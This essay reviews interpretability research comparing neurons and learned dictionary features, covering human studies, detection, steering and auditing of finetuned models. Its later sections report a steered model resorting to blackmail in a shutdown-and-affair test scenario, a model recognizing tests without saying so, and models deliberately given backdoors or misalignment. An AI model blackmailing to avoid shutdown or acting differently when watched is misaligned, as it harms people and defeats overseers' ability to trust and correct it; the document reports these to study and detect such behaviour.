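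A small rise in loss can also mean a large loss of ability, because loss falls quickly early in training and later improvements take much more computation. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) reports that inserting a TopK autoencoder into GPT-4 raised its loss to that of a model trained with 10% of the computation. That result is from 2024, and newer dictionaries may do better. The same point applies to neurons. In Bushnaq and colleagues' small language model, a 4.8% rise in loss returned the model to the level it had reached with 27% of its training compute. Removing most of a model's neurons for a 2.9% rise in loss may therefore reduce its ability more than it appears to.

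Scores that compare the damage with that from total ablation can look even better. Suppose a model's loss is normally 2.5, rises to 12.5 when researchers ablate a layer's activations, and is 3.0 when they substitute the dictionary's reconstruction. The dictionary has recovered 95% of the difference, but the typical probability of the correct token has fallen by 39%. Circuit faithfulness scores also depend on a baseline, so a score of 0.95 does not mean that the circuit contains 95% of the relevant mechanism.

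### Why small circuits do not add up to a short account

Arora and colleagues needed about 200 neurons to explain subject–verb agreement in a model with 8 billion parameters. The largest OLMo and Granite models, which are similar in size, needed 105,000 and 170,000 neurons per token, respectively, to predict ordinary text. The counts differ mostly because of how much the neurons have to explain in each test.

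The agreement test measures only the difference between two scores. Suppose that after "The parents", the model gives "are" a score of 12 and "is" a score of 8. Neurons that activate when a verb is likely may have added 5 to both. Without them, the scores would be 7 and 3, and another word might score highest, but the difference would still be 4. The circuit for agreement can therefore leave these neurons out, even though the model needs them to produce a sensible sentence.

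Fixing the other neurons at their average activations also helps the circuit. All the test sentences stop just before a verb, so the averages already contain the information that a verb should come next. The circuit only has to supply what varies between sentences, mainly whether the subject is singular or plural. In ordinary text, the topic, language, grammar and much else also vary, so the model has to work them out too.

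Explaining the whole model would mean explaining a very large number of behaviours. If each one had 200 neurons of its own, about 2,300 behaviours would use up all the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The model can do more than that, so its circuits must share neurons. Sharing shortens the list of units but complicates their descriptions, because a description that works for one task may be wrong for another. Researchers would also have to explain which circuits become active in a given context and how they affect one another.

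Turner and colleagues describe the more ambitious goal as a global description, one that holds in every context, as the text of a computer program does. Such a description has to include every connection that matters on any text, whereas a circuit for a particular prompt can omit those the prompt doesn't use. Llama 3.1 8B has about 100 billion possible direct connections from neurons in one layer to neurons in later ones, more than ten times the number of weights in the model, so an explanation that listed them all would be longer than the network itself.

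Most of these connections may be unimportant, but researchers can't tell which ones from size alone, since interference weights can also be large. Even perfect features would have this problem, because they would still have to interact through the same narrow residual stream. Turner and colleagues hope that identifying interference weights accurately would let researchers delete them and recover a much sparser set of connections.

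## Which units are easier to understand and more useful

A short, accurate explanation is little help if people can't understand or use its units. Researchers have tested human understanding mostly on image networks, because a participant can judge a set of photographs in seconds. The evidence on practical uses, such as detecting harmful text or finding hidden behaviour, comes mainly from language models.

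### Neurons and dictionary elements in the same test

Colin and colleagues compared neurons and learned directions in a study with 481 participants, much larger than Dey and colleagues' AlexNet study. They took 80 neurons from each of two networks that classify photographs, ResNet50 and VGG16, and paired each neuron with a dictionary element from the same layer.

In each trial, a participant saw nine photographs on the right that strongly activated a unit and nine on the left that did not. Two new photographs appeared between the two groups, and the participant had to choose the one that shared a visual pattern with the group on the right. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Each participant completed 40 trials, either all with neurons or all with dictionary elements.

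The team found the dictionary element for each neuron in three steps:

1. They selected the 300 photographs that activated the neuron most.
2. They recorded the activations of the neuron's whole layer on those photographs and fitted a dictionary of ten elements with non-negative matrix factorization.
3. They chose the element that was most often the strongest of the ten.

They preferred this method to a sparse autoencoder partly because it is less sensitive to training settings.

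A direction could be easy to recognize but irrelevant to the network's answer, so the team estimated each unit's importance by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the class score. Dictionary elements were about as important as their paired neurons in ResNet50 and slightly more important in VGG16.

In the first experiment, participants could sometimes choose the right photograph without understanding the unit. For example, if a neuron responds to fish scales, the photographs on the right mostly show fish, while those on the left may show dogs, so someone could pick the new photograph of a fish without noticing the scales. To prevent this, the team repeated the experiment with left-hand photographs from the same categories as those on the right, or from a broader category where necessary. They then applied the same control to VGG16.

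| Network | Control for category | Dictionary elements | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | No | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| ResNet50 | Yes | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| VGG16 | Yes | 81.5% | 77.1% |

All three differences were statistically significant. In ResNet50, the gap was 4.7 points without the control and 8.9 points with it, so guessing by category is unlikely to explain the dictionary's advantage. Participants could still often make sense of neurons. If they either recognized the pattern or guessed at random, the 76.2% score for neurons means that they recognized it in about 52% of trials, compared with about 70% for the dictionary's score of 85.1%.

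The advantage was larger in deeper layers. Scores for dictionary elements rose with depth in both networks, with correlations of 0.35 and 0.38. For neurons, the correlations were 0.09 in ResNet50 and 0.24 in VGG16, and neither was significant after the team corrected for multiple comparisons.

Colin and colleagues note that their results may not apply to a dictionary for a whole layer, because they fitted each dictionary to images selected using one neuron's activations. They also note that they tested only two networks. After looking through the trials, they judged that their control for category had only partly worked.

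The pairing of units may also have favoured the dictionary. Suppose that 60% of a neuron's strongest photographs show cats and 40% show cars, and that the most common dictionary element responds only to the cats. Participants would then see cats and cars for the neuron but only cats for the dictionary element. The element would be easier to recognize, but someone who studied it alone would miss the neuron's response to cars. Researchers could test for this effect by sorting each neuron's photographs into groups, as Tigges and colleagues do with modes, and showing participants one group at a time. If neurons then scored as well as dictionary elements, the dictionary's advantage would come from the sorting rather than from the new directions.

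### Axis-alignment and the ranking of networks

Colin and colleagues also measured how close their dictionary elements were to single neurons. For an element d in a layer of p neurons, its axis-alignment is

H(d) = (√p − ‖d‖₁ / ‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1)

where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the element's weights and ‖d‖₂ is its length. The weights are never negative here. With four neurons, the measure gives these values.

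| Weights | Sum | Length | Axis-alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (3, 4, 0, 0) | 7 | 5 | 0.6 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The average was 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16. In a layer of 256 neurons, a direction with equal weights on 100 neurons would score 0.40, and one with equal weights on about 86 would score 0.45. The elements in both networks were therefore far from single neurons, and the networks differed modestly.

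Whether ResNet50 looked more interpretable than VGG16 depended on the units tested. The two networks scored about the same on neurons (76.2% for ResNet50 and 77.1% for VGG16), but ResNet50 scored 3.6 points higher on dictionary elements. An earlier study that used an automated measure and tested only neurons had put VGG16 slightly ahead. Colin and colleagues conclude that ResNet50 has more superposition, and that testing only its neurons therefore makes it look less interpretable than it is.

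The change in ranking is a good reason not to compare networks by their neurons alone. The superposition explanation is less certain. Ten elements had to describe the activity of a whole layer, so they had to combine neurons even if every neuron represented one thing. Neurons that are often active together, such as detectors for fins and scales, would also lower the axis-alignment without any superposition. The two networks also differ in many other ways, so a difference of 0.05 can't establish the cause.

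### Larger and newer vision models

If neurons are hard to understand because a network has too few of them, larger networks should be easier to understand. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this with more than 1,900 participants and nine models. The models ranged in size from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

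The task was similar to the one described above, with about 84 units from each of nine models. Scores were around 80% for all nine when the reference images were photographs. No model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and neither larger size nor more training data improved interpretability.

The high scores also depended on extreme activations. In the standard version, one of the two new photographs was among those in the dataset that activated the unit most, and the other was among those that activated it least. For two models, Zimmermann and colleagues also tested photographs with less extreme activations, keeping the same reference images. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, and units that were easy to read in the standard version were not reliably easy in the harder ones. The distribution of activations tapered off smoothly, so the harder photographs didn't seem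 to produce a different kind of response. The participants had learned to recognize a unit's strongest responses without understanding much of its other behaviour.

These researchers assumed that features line up with single neurons, so a larger model could have more readable features that their test missed. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) avoided this assumption by training sparse autoencoders on six vision transformers. Two were supervised models, trained to name the object in a photograph. The other four were foundation models, which learn general-purpose representations from large collections of images, some with captions.

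Participants did two tasks. In the first, they clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected a feature to be active. A score of 50 corresponds to a random click, and 100 to a click on the point where the feature is most active. In the second, they described the feature in words, and a separate model scored how well the description matched image patches that activated the feature. A mismatched description scores about 0.19.

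| Model | Training | Location score | Description score | Confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | foundation | 71.0 | 0.259 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | foundation | 80.0 | 0.260 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | foundation | 79.7 | 0.266 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | foundation | 71.4 | 0.253 | 3.38 |

The foundation models scored lower on both tasks, although DINOv3 and CLIP were close to the smaller supervised model at locating features. Performance on standard vision benchmarks did not predict either score. Features were easier to understand in models where they responded to small regions of an image, though six models are too few to establish why. People's confidence was a poor guide to their scores, since it was highest for DINOv2, which had the lowest location score.

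This study shows that some networks are less readable than others even when learned features replace neurons as the units. Because it used learned features for every model, it can't show whether neurons would have done worse.

The same paper also shows a weakness in the older task. The researchers replaced the strongly activating reference photographs with ones from the middle of the activation range, which carry little information about the unit. Participants should have been right 50% of the time, but they scored 60% for ResNet-50 and 53% for a vision transformer, apparently by working out what the unit did not respond to. ResNet-50's published score of 83% is 23 points above its baseline, while the transformer's 80% is 27 points above, so their order reverses. Neurons and dictionary elements could also have different baselines, a problem that the control for category should reduce but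 may not remove.

### How the vision and language results fit together

People found dictionary elements easier to recognize than neurons in ResNet50 and VGG16. Recent work on language models reports that neurons are readable. These findings can both be correct, because the studies covered different networks and used different standards.

How readable neurons are depends heavily on the network. Cammarata made the last layer of InceptionV1 readable by changing the network's architecture. So scores for ResNet50 and VGG16 may not apply to other image networks, let alone transformers trained on text.

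The studies also use different activation ranges. Tigges and colleagues focus on the highest and lowest 3% of a neuron's activations, while the vision study took its reference photographs for neurons from the top 0.3% (150 of 50,000). These percentages aren't directly comparable, since one counts activations on tokens and the other counts photographs, but weak activations clearly did not cause the neurons' lower scores in the vision study. The range matters more for how far each result generalises. Zimmermann and colleagues' harder trials show how quickly human understanding can break down when activations are less extreme. Shabalin and Piotrowski found a related pattern in language models, where neurons matched transcoder features at the strongest activations but were less coherent across the whole range.

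The studies differ most in who judges the units and what the judges have to do. In the vision studies, people looked for a visual pattern that a set of photographs shared. In Tigges and colleagues' study, AI models wrote and tested descriptions of the neurons. A neuron with two unrelated modes would confuse a person looking for one common pattern, but a written description could list both.

Shone and Dunlap instead judge a neuron by what it adds to the model's output. Their "John" neuron would probably do badly on a test of what its inputs have in common, but its output is easy to understand.

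A high score for neurons doesn't show that they are better than learned features, which might score even higher with the same judge. Human evidence suggests that dictionary elements have more recognizable top examples than neurons, though this is a narrower question than which units are better.

### Neurons as detectors

Shone and Dunlap's second article, published in November 2026, tests whether neurons are useful for safety work. Unlike sparse autoencoders, classifiers and most steering methods, neurons need no extra training or labelled examples, so a researcher only has to find the relevant ones.

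Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons in open-weight models, based on the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions, and readouts from the J-lens, which estimates the words that a neuron's output vector promotes. To detect harmful text, they then checked whether the chosen neurons were active, without training anything on examples of harm.

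These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search or a similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The classifiers have an advantage because they can learn a separate weight for every activation. Neurons are therefore most promising for detecting kinds of harm that nobody has labelled yet.

Sparse autoencoders have often failed to outperform simpler methods. In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues tested them on a wide range of classification tasks, including ones with few or unreliable labels, and found no consistent advantage over ordinary classifiers. The same year, Wu and colleagues found that simple baselines beat sparse autoencoders at both detecting concepts and steering models, and that prompting was the most effective way to steer. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported negative results on practical tasks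 and gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

These comparisons are good evidence against using a dictionary when labelled examples are available, but much weaker evidence against using one to explore a model without knowing what to look for. A classifier can only detect what its examples define, while a researcher may find a concept in a dictionary that they hadn't considered.

Labels can also fail to separate two concepts. If all the nurses in a set of biographies are women and all the professors are men, a classifier trained on them to recognize professions may learn gender instead, and no example in the data would reveal the mistake. In 2024, Marks and colleagues handled a case like this by identifying the learned features that responded to gender and removing them, without any data that separated gender from profession. A simple method that deletes tokens later worked well on the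 same task, so it was an easier test than it had seemed. The argument for units found without labels still applies to harder cases, but it supports neurons as much as dictionary features, since neurons don't need labels either.

### Choosing a unit for steering

To steer a model with a neuron, a researcher adds a multiple of its output vector w to the residual stream h:

h′ = h + c · w

The sign of c matters. For example, a researcher would choose a negative c to make the model write "John" using the "John" neuron. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons' output vectors steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Neurons therefore seem better for steering than for detection, where trained classifiers usually outperform them.

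Choosing the right unit is difficult, as Anthropic's Goel, Kauvar and Turner showed with two features from a cross-layer transcoder. Both features promoted words related to green, and both were active on the word "green" and when the model answered a question about the colour of grass. Inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect.

The features differed in which later features they influenced. The one that had no effect on the question about grass was connected to features for writing colours as codes in web pages. When the team asked the model for the code for green, inhibiting this feature changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

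The team then collected ten groups of three to five features that looked alike. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a particular prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features from most to least likely to be the right one, and the team scored the position of the correct feature:

score = (position − 1) / (number of features − 1)

A perfect ranking scores 0, and random guessing averages 0.5.

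| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Strongest examples | 0.457 |
| Strongest examples and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Strongest examples and later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of five, a score of 0.457 puts the correct feature at position 2.8 on average and 0.355 puts it at 2.4, while guessing would put it at 3. Connections therefore improved the ranking, but it remained poor even with all the information. The test used only ten groups, all chosen because their features were hard to tell apart, so it can't show how often the problem arises in practice.

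The more important result may be that the strongest examples helped so little, because researchers rely on them most to interpret units. A unit can have a clear meaning and still be the wrong one to change. This also limits what the human studies can show, because people can recognize a pattern in a unit's top images without learning how the network uses that unit.

The same approach helped in a safety test in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognizes the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. The team found several features related to desperation, but only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than describing it. Strengthening that feature made the model resort to blackmail, while strengthening the others did not.

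Goel and colleagues expect the approach to work for any unit that writes a vector to the residual stream, which would include neurons, though they tested only learned features. Shone and Dunlap's use of the J-lens partly resembles this approach, because the J-lens includes the average effect of later layers, but it does not show which later units produce that effect.

### Finding hidden behaviour in finetuned models

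Neurons also make it easier to study how finetuning changes a model. Finetuning starts from the original model's weights, so each neuron in the finetuned model has a counterpart in the original. Shone and Dunlap compared these pairs. A researcher using a dictionary would first need to check that it still fits the finetuned model, or train a new one and match its features to the old ones.

Researchers tested the approach on models that had deliberately been given unwanted behaviour. Some had backdoors, which make a model behave differently when a particular trigger appears. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples leads to bad behaviour in unrelated situations. A third set had undergone subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a preference from seemingly unrelated data, such as lists of numbers.

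Shone and Dunlap identified neurons behind the trained behaviour and built auditing methods that find it from the weights. Their comparison indicates that finetuning reuses functions that neurons had learned in pretraining. If this holds generally, a description of a neuron in the original model would still be useful after finetuning, and an auditor could focus on the neurons that changed.

The test models may make this look easier than it would be in practice. Researchers usually create such behaviour by finetuning on a narrow set of examples, which can leave clearer traces than ordinary training on varied data. An unwanted tendency that develops during broad training might involve small changes to many neurons, and most of the neurons that changed could be unrelated to it.

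Auditors may not need to choose a unit. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method for translating a whole activation vector into ordinary language. The method starts with two copies of the model under study. One turns an activation vector into a written description, and the other predicts the vector from the description alone. Reinforcement learning trains both to make the predicted vector match the original, so the description has to carry information about the activations.

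Auditing agents with access to these descriptions did better than baseline methods at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and could succeed even without seeing its training data. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model had recognized a test but its output didn't mention it. The team checked these findings with other methods.

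This is probably the strongest practical result for a method that doesn't divide the activations into units. However, a description doesn't identify the neurons or features that carry the information, or show how the model computed it. The training rewards descriptions for helping to rebuild the activations, so a description could contain errors that don't affect the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training directly encourages faithful explanations.

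Anthropic's priorities have moved in the same direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the company's interpretability team had historically focused on breaking models into interpretable components and describing how they interact. Over the previous year, it had shifted towards work likely to help AI safety within 18 months, and towards describing models at several levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output may no longer be enough to catch bad behaviour. Another is the growing need to investigate real incidents. Lindsey presents the shift as a response to urgent needs, not as a finding that neurons or learned features are the wrong units.
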